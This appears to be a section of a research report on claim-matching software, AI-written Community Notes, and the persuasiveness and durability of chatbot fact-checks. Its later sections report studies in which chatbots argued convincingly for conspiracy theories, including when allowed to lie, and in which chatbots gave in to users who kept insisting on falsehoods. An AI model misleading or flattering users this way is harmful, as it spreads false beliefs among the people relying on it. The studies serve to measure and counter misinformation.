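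### Three posts and a threshold

The software reports a candidate as a match only if its similarity reaches a set threshold. The table shows invented similarities for three posts, but the claim about Kanye West and Kim Kardashian comes from the Snopes archive that Shaar and colleagues used.

| New post | Closest claim in the archive | Similarity | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lad chained his bike to a tree in 1914, went to war and never came home" | A boy chained this bicycle to a tree when he left for war in 1914 | 0.88 | Yes |
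| "He promised he'd come back for it", above the photograph of the bicycle | A boy chained this bicycle to a tree when he left for war in 1914 | 0.35 | Yes |
| "Kim Kardashian and Kanye West are divorcing", posted in February 2021 | Kanye West and Kim Kardashian announced in October 2018 that they were divorcing | 0.92 | No |

With a threshold of 0.7, the software correctly matches the first bicycle post but misses the second, which relies on the photograph to make the claim. It also matches the divorce post to the 2018 rumour. That rumour was false, but Kardashian filed for divorce in February 2021, so a "false" label on the post would be wrong.

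No threshold classifies all three correctly. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch the second bicycle post, but also many unrelated posts. Raising it to 0.9 would lose the first bicycle post and still make the mistake about the divorce. Changing the date in a claim completely changes its meaning but hardly affects its wording, so the software has to compare dates separately.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs the model that makes the final decision not to reject a claim about the current year just because a source gives a different figure for another year. Places and names need the same care, particularly when people reuse wording such as "this video shows event X". Vykopal and colleagues reviewed 420 wrong decisions and found that in about 65% the model had matched a post to a fact-check merely because they shared a topic, such as vaccination. Claims involving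 numbers and dates remain a research problem, and *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) made them one of its three competition tasks.

The trade-off in setting a threshold also depends on how many posts repeat an archived claim. In the example below, which also uses invented figures, 100 of every 1,000 posts do.

| Threshold | Repeats found, out of 100 | Wrong matches, out of 900 other posts | Share of matches that are correct |
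|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70 | 9 | 89% |
| Loose | 95 | 90 | 51% |

The loose threshold wrongly matches only one in ten of the other posts, but there are so many of these posts that nearly half of its matches are wrong. This may be acceptable to a fact-checker, who can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds, but the matches would be a poor basis for labelling posts automatically.

### Accuracy across languages

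*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 31 teams submitted claim-matching systems. For each social media post, a system had to return ten fact-checked claims, and it succeeded if at least one was a correct match.

The best system succeeded for 96.0% of posts when the fact-check was in the same language and 85.9% when it could be in another. BM25, a much older method that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, succeeded for 81.2% and 60.3% using English translations. Embeddings therefore help most when a claim has spread into another language, as resurgent claims often do.

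Two ways of handling several languages worked about equally well. One leading team translated everything into English, retrieved 50 candidate fact-checks and had a language model rerank them. Another used a multilingual embedding model on the original texts, with no reranking. Both scored 93.8% on posts in the same language as the fact-check. Several leading teams also trained their embedding models on claims that resemble a post but do not match it.

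Peng and colleagues conclude that systems still have difficulty with languages missing from their training examples, in this case Polish and Turkish. Most teams scored lower on these two languages than their own average. But the winning system scored higher on both (92.6% and 94.8%) than on English (91.6%), which had plenty of training examples. The size of the archive may be part of the reason, since systems had to search 145,287 claims for English posts, compared with 8,796 for Polish and 583 for Thai, where the winner scored 99.5%.

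The cross-language result is also limited, because 2,337 of the 5,322 test pairs combined a Hindi post with an English fact-check, and few pairs involved two languages other than English. A system could score well without being able to match, for example, a Polish post to a Thai fact-check.

More importantly for automatic labelling, every post in the test had a matching fact-check, and systems were not penalised for returning nine wrong claims with the right one. The competition therefore measured how well software finds an existing match, but not how often it would wrongly match an unchecked claim. Some correct matches were missing from the answer key, so the scores may be slightly too low as a measure of retrieval.

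### Reworded and edited claims

People often change a claim when they repeat it. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o edit claims in several ways and measured how far the right fact-check dropped in the ranking. A post with one correct fact-check scores 1 if that fact-check comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, with 0 if it is outside the top 20. The table gives average scores for a small, widely used embedding model and a much larger one, before and after each edit.

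| Edit | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and slang | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| Negation | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.97 → 0.94 |
| Replaced names | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 0.74 → 0.65 | 0.97 → 0.96 |

Rewriting claims with a language model did little harm to matching in the same tests. Scores changed by −1.7 to +5.3 percentage points, depending on the embedding model. Some models did worse at matching rewritten claims to full articles, but reranking recovered most of the loss. Magomere and colleagues suggest the rewrites help because they work like a reworded search query. AI makes variants easy to produce, but software seems to match a fluent paraphrase more easily than a post full of typos. Someone trying to evade the software might have more success by rewriting a claim repeatedly until it was missed.

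Some of the weaknesses are easy to fix. One embedding model lost 35 points when a claim was in all capitals, which developers can avoid by converting all text to lower case. Having GPT-4o tidy each claim before the search raised the small model's score on misspelled claims from 0.68 to 0.78. Additional training on matched pairs raised it further, to 0.89.

Replaced names are a harder problem because the edit can create a new claim. Magomere and colleagues give the example of changing "a Harvard study" to "an Oxford study". A fact-check that refutes the finding itself covers both versions, but one that only establishes that Harvard published no such study does not cover the Oxford version. A system trained to ignore changes of name would find more variants but would also make more mistakes like the one about the divorce.

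A different risk is that software will label a denial as false. A post that says the bicycle story is untrue should lead to the same fact-check as a post that tells it, but only the second should be labelled "false". Software that labels posts therefore has to identify whether a post supports or denies a claim, as well as which claim it is about.

The scores were much lower on newer claims from another platform. These were longer, covered different topics and came from Meedan, a non-profit that helps fact-checkers run tiplines, where people send in messages they want checked. The large model scored 0.64 and the small one 0.53, and even the best combination of fixes reached only 0.65. Resurgent claims are easier to match in one respect, because their subject is already in the archive, but they often return in a new form and on a new platform, so the score of 0.98 overstates how well matching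 works on them.

### Giving a chatbot the right fact-check

The experiment that Stanford Cyber Policy Center summarised shows how much a successful match helps. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings a claim had received. They compared standard models with models that reason before answering and models that search the web, using about 6,100 claims for the main comparison.

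Reasoning raised the F1 score by only 0.06 on average, and one model got slightly worse. Web search raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 0.50, which would take it from about 0.27 to 0.77, and that of its smaller version by 0.35. Google's Gemini models did worse with search. They almost never cited a web page, while the OpenAI models linked to the exact PolitiFact article in about 45% of their answers.

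The researchers then built an archive of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, software retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries and gave them to the model. This raised scores by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. Even the version of GPT-4o with web search gained 0.16.

Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that recognised the right summary could copy the answer. The experiment is therefore a good test of how models handle resurgent claims, but a weak test of whether they can investigate a claim. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it.

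Finding the right summary was unusually easy, however, because the software searched with PolitiFact's own wording of the claim and the name of the person who made it. The right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time. A misspelled post or a captioned photograph would be harder to match. The models are also old by now, so their scores without help probably understate what current chatbots can do. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) varied the amount of text given to models and the position of the relevant passage, and found that how the evidence is presented also matters.

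### Tools that people already use

Fact-checkers were among the first users of claim matching. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) reported that Full Fact was testing a tool internally. It also noted that Google's public search tool for fact-checks could not handle long, complex claims.

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a more recent tool that runs in a web browser and compares text from a page with a multilingual database of debunked claims. One of its two search methods uses only the first 100 characters of the text, to avoid distant matches, and shows results that score above 40 on the database's own scale. The user gets a link to each fact-check and decides whether it applies, which makes a wrong match less harmful.

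X, formerly Twitter, relies on its users to write short corrections, called Community Notes, and to rate one another's. A note appears on a post only if enough raters with different perspectives find it helpful, as DiResta (2026) explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*.

Contributors can also write a note about an image, and X then shows the note on other posts with a matching picture. This addresses a problem Friggeri and colleagues found on Facebook, where new uploads went uncorrected. The note works best if it describes the picture itself, for example by identifying a video as a collapsed mine in Congo in 2023, because that description is accurate wherever the video appears. A note only that the video does not show Nepal would be useless on a post about another disaster.

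X now lets AI systems write notes too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and models write notes but only people rate them, and X adopted this arrangement. Indicator has reported that eight AI bots write half of X's Community Notes, according to its *AI Community Notes tracker*. DiResta wrote in October 2026 that X itself runs the six that dominate the programme.

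In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), researchers ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. More than 42,000 people rated the notes, and raters across the political spectrum judged the AI notes more favourably. The researchers caution that it is harder to compare how many notes of each kind were eventually shown, because X's rules made AI and human notes appear at different times.

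X's own evaluation, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), reports that AI writers make the programme faster and increase the number of notes people see. Speed matters for a returning claim because a correction can do little for people who saw the post before the note appeared. But neither study measured how often the notes addressed already debunked claims, so whether AI writers help to limit resurgence is unknown.

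### The archive that matching depends on

Claim matching works only if somebody has already checked the claim. Shaar and colleagues counted 237 active fact-checking organisations in 2020, using a list kept by the Duke Reporters' Lab. Saju and colleagues put the number at more than 400 in 2025, with about 110,000 fact-checks a year. The 110,000 figure comes from a 2021 source, so it doesn't measure how much fact-checkers publish now that they have lost some of their support from technology companies.

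The largest change was at Meta, which used to pay independent organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram in the United States. In January 2025 it announced that it would end that programme, which it replaced with its own version of Community Notes. The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide American vote under the new system. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed notes from the campaign and found that amateurs behave differently from professional fact-checkers.

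Meta kept the professional programme elsewhere. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works*, updated in March 2026, says the Spanish organisation still takes part. It quotes Meta's figures that at least 53% of European users, and 59% of those in Spain, decide not to share a post after seeing a warning that it is false. Some of them might have changed their minds anyway, and Maldita.es has an interest in the programme's survival. Still, these warnings show people an existing fact-check when they are about to spread the claim again.

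The programme also helped researchers build matching software. Peng and colleagues' competition used a dataset that took some of its pairs from Facebook and Instagram warnings, which each linked a post to a fact-check about it. Without professional fact-checkers making those links, researchers will have fewer new American examples for training and testing the software.

Google has also withdrawn some support, announcing in June 2025 that it would stop showing fact-check labels in ordinary search results. People who search for an old rumour can still find the fact-checking articles, but they no longer see the verdict beside the link. Fact-checkers also have less reason to add ClaimReview records to their articles, and both Saju and colleagues and *VeriTaS* used those records to collect claims.

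Professional fact-checks are still needed alongside Community Notes, because many notes cite them. Maldita.es examined all the notes on X from 2024 and found that fact-checkers were the third most cited source. Notes that linked to them were more likely to win agreement among raters. Those figures predate the AI writers that now produce many of the notes and may choose different sources. DiResta found that many websites make access difficult for bots, which could keep an AI writer from reading a relevant online article.

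These cuts make it harder to correct new claims than old ones. Software can keep matching posts to the existing articles about the bicycle and the "money bags" calendar for as long as those articles stay online. The cuts will affect the correction of returning claims later, when those that nobody checked in 2025 or 2026 start to come back.

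## Whether corrections delivered by AI persuade people, and for how long

A fact-check that somebody read in March may have lost most of its effect by the time the claim returns in September. Chatbots could make this matter less, because anyone who sees the claim again could ask about it on the spot and get the correction again. For that to work, people have to ask, the chatbot has to answer correctly, and they have to believe the answer. Unless they ask every time they see the claim, the effect of one answer also has to last.

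### Asking a chatbot under a post

X users can ask for a fact-check by tagging a chatbot in a reply to a post. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025, sent to X's own chatbot, Grok, or to a rival, Perplexity. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Indicator reported that some version of "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

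On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did, and the difference between their agreement rate and the rate among fact-checkers was not statistically significant.

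The answer also depended on which bot people asked. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other false. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) also reports that, of the posts Community Notes had called misleading, the bots rated 21% to 28% as true.

Most of the requests concerned politics, economics and current events, where a correction may not exist yet. Cameron Martel, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Glauser that AI can be very helpful with often-repeated myths but struggles with breaking news. The bots' error rate for old claims that resurface is therefore probably lower than these figures suggest, although the study does not report old and new claims separately.

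Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When the researchers named the bot, reactions to Grok, but not to Perplexity, differed by party.

AI answers may be replacing Community Notes on X. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how much people would have used Community Notes if Grok had never launched on X. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, new notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below the projection. Other changes at X in those months could have contributed. If Grok caused the shortfall, the change is bad for correcting resurgent claims, because a note appears on the post for everyone who sees it, including people who would never have thought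 to ask Grok.

### A correct verdict is not always enough

An earlier experiment was much less encouraging. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw fact-checks written by people, a third saw ChatGPT's assessment below every headline, and a fourth could click a button to see that assessment. The table shows how ChatGPT rated the headlines.

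| Headlines | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, which is the percentage of true headlines that people believe minus the percentage of false ones. Somebody who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones scores 60 − 30 = 30 points. The human fact-checks raised average discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's assessments lowered it by 4.5 points when everyone had to see them, though that drop could be due to chance. They had almost no effect when people could choose whether to see them.

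ChatGPT misled people when its answers were wrong or uncertain. Belief in the true headlines that it labeled false fell by about 13 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it gave uncertain answers about rose by 9 points, perhaps because people took the uncertainty as a sign that the story might be true.

ChatGPT's verdicts did not significantly reduce belief in the 18 false headlines it rated correctly, which are the headlines most relevant to debunked claims. The human fact-checks barely reduced belief in false headlines either. Almost 16 points of their 18-point advantage came from increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT was bad at confirming true news than that it was worse than people at debunking false news.

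That version, ChatGPT 3.5, could not search the web, and often answered that a story was possible but that it had no information about it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, which searched the web and had instructions to cite a fact-checking site if possible. In two experiments, 705 Americans each rated their trust in eight headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, asked the chatbot about each one and rated it again. All the headlines came from the previous six months.

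Trust in false headlines fell by 0.78 points in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second when the chatbot called them false. Trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 and 1.09 points when it called them true. He and colleagues suggest their results differ from DeVerna's because their chatbot could search, their headlines were more recent, and people could talk to the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot.

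Their experiments had no group that rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot, so part of the change in trust could come from rating them a second time. Repeated rating cannot explain most of the change, because trust moved in the direction of the chatbot's verdict even when the verdict was wrong. Trust fell by about a point for true headlines that the chatbot called false. It rose for false headlines that the chatbot called true, by 0.45 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second.

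The chatbot's verdicts were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on its settings and the type of headline. If it rejected nine out of ten false headlines and endorsed the tenth, average trust in them would fall by (9 × 0.78 − 0.45) / 10, or about 0.66 points, based on the figures from the first experiment. So a chatbot can reduce belief in debunked claims overall while persuading some people that one of them is true.

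The researchers also tested whether people accept corrections from a chatbot with opposing politics. They built a left-leaning version that searched outlets such as The Guardian and a right-leaning one that searched outlets such as Fox News, and instructed each to reflect its political leaning. Trust in false headlines fell by about the same amount however far people thought the chatbot was from their own politics. This perceived distance made a difference only for true headlines that clashed with a participant's views. Chatbots that seemed more distant raised trust in those headlines less.

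This seems to conflict with the party split over Grok. The results may differ because most Americans have heard of Grok and its owner, Elon Musk, while participants in the experiment knew only which outlets its chatbots used.

### Conversations with people who believe a conspiracy theory

The most striking claims for AI corrections come from longer conversations. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some then discussed the theory with the model, which was given their reasons and rating and instructed to persuade them out of the belief. A control group discussed a neutral topic. The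 conversations had three rounds and averaged just over eight minutes.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed the theory than in the control group, a 21% reduction from the starting level. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points, or a 19% reduction. More than a quarter of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

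The researchers contacted the participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Participants' belief had not measurably changed since the end of the conversation. The estimated change after two months was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about two points either way. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their starting level of belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. By comparison, the corrections in Coppock and colleagues' panels lost half their effect within a week.

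*Science* later attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand published corrected data, which lowered the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The corrected analyses still show a reduction of about 20% that persists at two months. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

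Experiments on other beliefs found similar immediate effects. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Discussing their particular claim with an AI reduced their confidence in it more than simply being told it was incorrect. Confidence fell most among the strongest believers, though theirs also had the most room to fall. In ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, which covers 1,224 believers, conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reduced belief, and the summary calls the reduction durable.

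### What might make the effect last

The model's facts and evidence seem to account for most of the persuasion. *Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted under most of the changes. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the conversations worked equally well when people thought they were talking to a person.

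These findings explain why people change their minds better than they explain why the change lasts. It may last because the model answers the reasons each person gave, so those reasons no longer support the theory when it comes to mind again. An ordinary fact-check may leave some of them unanswered. People may also remember an argument better after taking part in it. But when Spearing and colleagues made readers answer questions about a fact-check, the correction had a larger effect that did not fade more slowly, so participation alone may not be enough to make a correction last.

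How long a correction lasts may also depend on the belief being corrected. Conspiracy theories that people have held for years differ from the campaign claims and COVID-19 rumours in most of the panels that found rapid fading. None of these studies separated the effect of the method from that of the subject by correcting the same claim with a conversation for some people and an ordinary fact-check for others, then questioning both groups two months later.

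*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI conversation against a written list of facts, but only on the day participants received them. Its two experiments recruited people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each experiment began within about a week of the event.

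Discussing the conspiracy theory lowered belief in it by 6.95 points in the Trump experiment and 7.48 in the Kirk experiment, compared with a conversation about cats and dogs. It lowered belief by 5.60 and 6.48 points more than a list of 15 sourced facts did, which means the list alone lowered belief by only about one point.

The effects were roughly half as large as those for the older theories in 2024. The experiments used different models and participants, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that a model would argue better when it can draw on years of investigations. After the attempt on Trump's life, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more often urged caution and asked questions. In 34 conversations about Kirk, it wrongly told people that he had not been murdered.

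The researchers then tested whether the conversations affected beliefs about later events. Two months after the first experiment, police arrested another gunman near Trump. People who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. But the conversations about Kirk did not significantly reduce conspiracy beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church soon afterwards. These two results leave open whether the effect carries over to later events. If it does, it would help against new claims that follow an old pattern as well as returning ones.

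No experiment described here measured belief in a claim that resurfaced after an AI had corrected it. The 2024 follow-ups asked people to rate the same theory again but did not show them a new post or a fabricated photograph supporting it. This is a serious gap, because in Craig and Vijaykumar's study belief rose within minutes when people read the corrected claims again. It is encouraging that belief stayed stable for two months, but the conversation's effect may not last once people see new evidence for the theory. Researchers could test this by showing half of the participants a new version of the claim at the follow-up. If they also let some of those people ask a chatbot about it, they could compare the effect of remembering a correction with that of getting another one.

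Relying on a new AI answer each time can weaken people's own judgement. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged items 21 percentage points more accurately with an AI's help. By the fourth week, however, they were 15.3 points worse at judging new items alone straight after using it, mainly because they missed more fake ones. Their unaided judgement before each session had not changed significantly. This looks more like a temporary drop in vigilance than a lost skill, but people could still be more likely to believe a debunked claim if they saw it just after using a chatbot to check other things.

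### The same method can spread false beliefs

People can also use the same kind of conversation to revive a claim. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

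| Model and instructions | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models were allowed to lie in every row except the third. Most were about as persuasive when arguing for the conspiracy theories as when arguing against them. In the experiments with GPT-4o, people also thought the model gave them more new information when it argued for the theory. Removing the safeguards made little difference because the standard version already complied.

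Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at raising belief in the theories, but hardly less effective at lowering it. In about 15% of these conversations, it did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that seemed to support the theory. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. These were leading models in early 2026, and their successors may behave differently. Still, the difference between them shows that developers can build a model that resists such instructions.

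The false beliefs were easy to reverse. In the first experiment, participants who had heard arguments for a theory then had a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19 points, to almost six points below its level before the first conversation. But the model that had misled them corrected itself immediately and admitted what it had done. People misled by a propagandist's chatbot would rarely get such a correction.

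Resurgence depends on what people post as well as what they believe, and arguing against the theory affected what people were willing to post more than arguing for it did. In the last experiment, people wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After the model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to share one opposing it rose by 22. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the proportion willing to share a supporting post rose by at most nine points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they think is plausible. The experiment measured only intentions, since nobody actually posted anything.

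Ordinary users could also talk a chatbot into agreeing with them. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which a user kept insisting on something false, such as that a square has five sides. The most resistant model agreed in 0.08% of its replies, and the least resistant in 12.3%. A believer who returns to a chatbot to defend an old claim might therefore get it to agree. A friendly manner could make this worse, because people trust a more conversational chatbot more even when it is wrong, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

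### Who asks for a check

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to read a correction or talk to a chatbot. Even so, 32 people dropped out of the debunking conversations about the assassination attempt on Trump, compared with three from the conversations about cats and dogs, although the debunking group was only about twice as large. Outside a study, people with no interest in questioning a claim would not start such a conversation.

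When DeVerna and colleagues let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessments of headlines, participants split into two groups of similar size. One group opened about 37 of the 40 assessments on average, and the other opened seven or eight. Participants were about as likely to check true headlines as false ones, so whether they opened an assessment seems to depend more on their habit of checking than on whether the headline looked suspicious.

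People who opened an assessment that correctly labeled a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not open it. People chose which assessments to open and may have opened those for stories they already found plausible, so the gap does not show that the assessments backfired. But it does suggest that some people see a correct verdict and ignore it. DeVerna told PsyPost that the team hoped to study why.

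Politics affects which AI people ask. On X, far more Republicans than Democrats requested fact-checks from Grok, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. In He and colleagues' second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. X users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, so at least some Republicans were checking their own side.

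People also differ in whether they accept the answer. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Younger people, people who already used ChatGPT and people who accepted the scientific consensus were more likely to find the exchange credible. The people who most needed correcting were therefore among the hardest to convince, unlike the committed election deniers in Hopkins and colleagues' experiments.

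None of these studies recorded whether people had seen a claim before they asked about it. The memory research gives some reason for concern, because people who have forgotten a correction may find the claim familiar, or even remember being told it was true, and so have little reason to check it. The people most likely to ask may instead be those who find the claim new or surprising, or who vaguely remember that something was wrong with it.

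Requests to Grok on X could help to settle this. Indicator runs a public tracker of the posts that draw the most requests, because a cluster of them is a good sign that a post may contain viral misinformation. Researchers could use claim-matching software to find which of those posts repeat a claim that fact-checkers had debunked, then compare how often people request a check when a claim first spreads and when it returns. If requests per view are lower when the claim returns, familiarity may be discouraging people from asking at the point when a correction is easiest to find.
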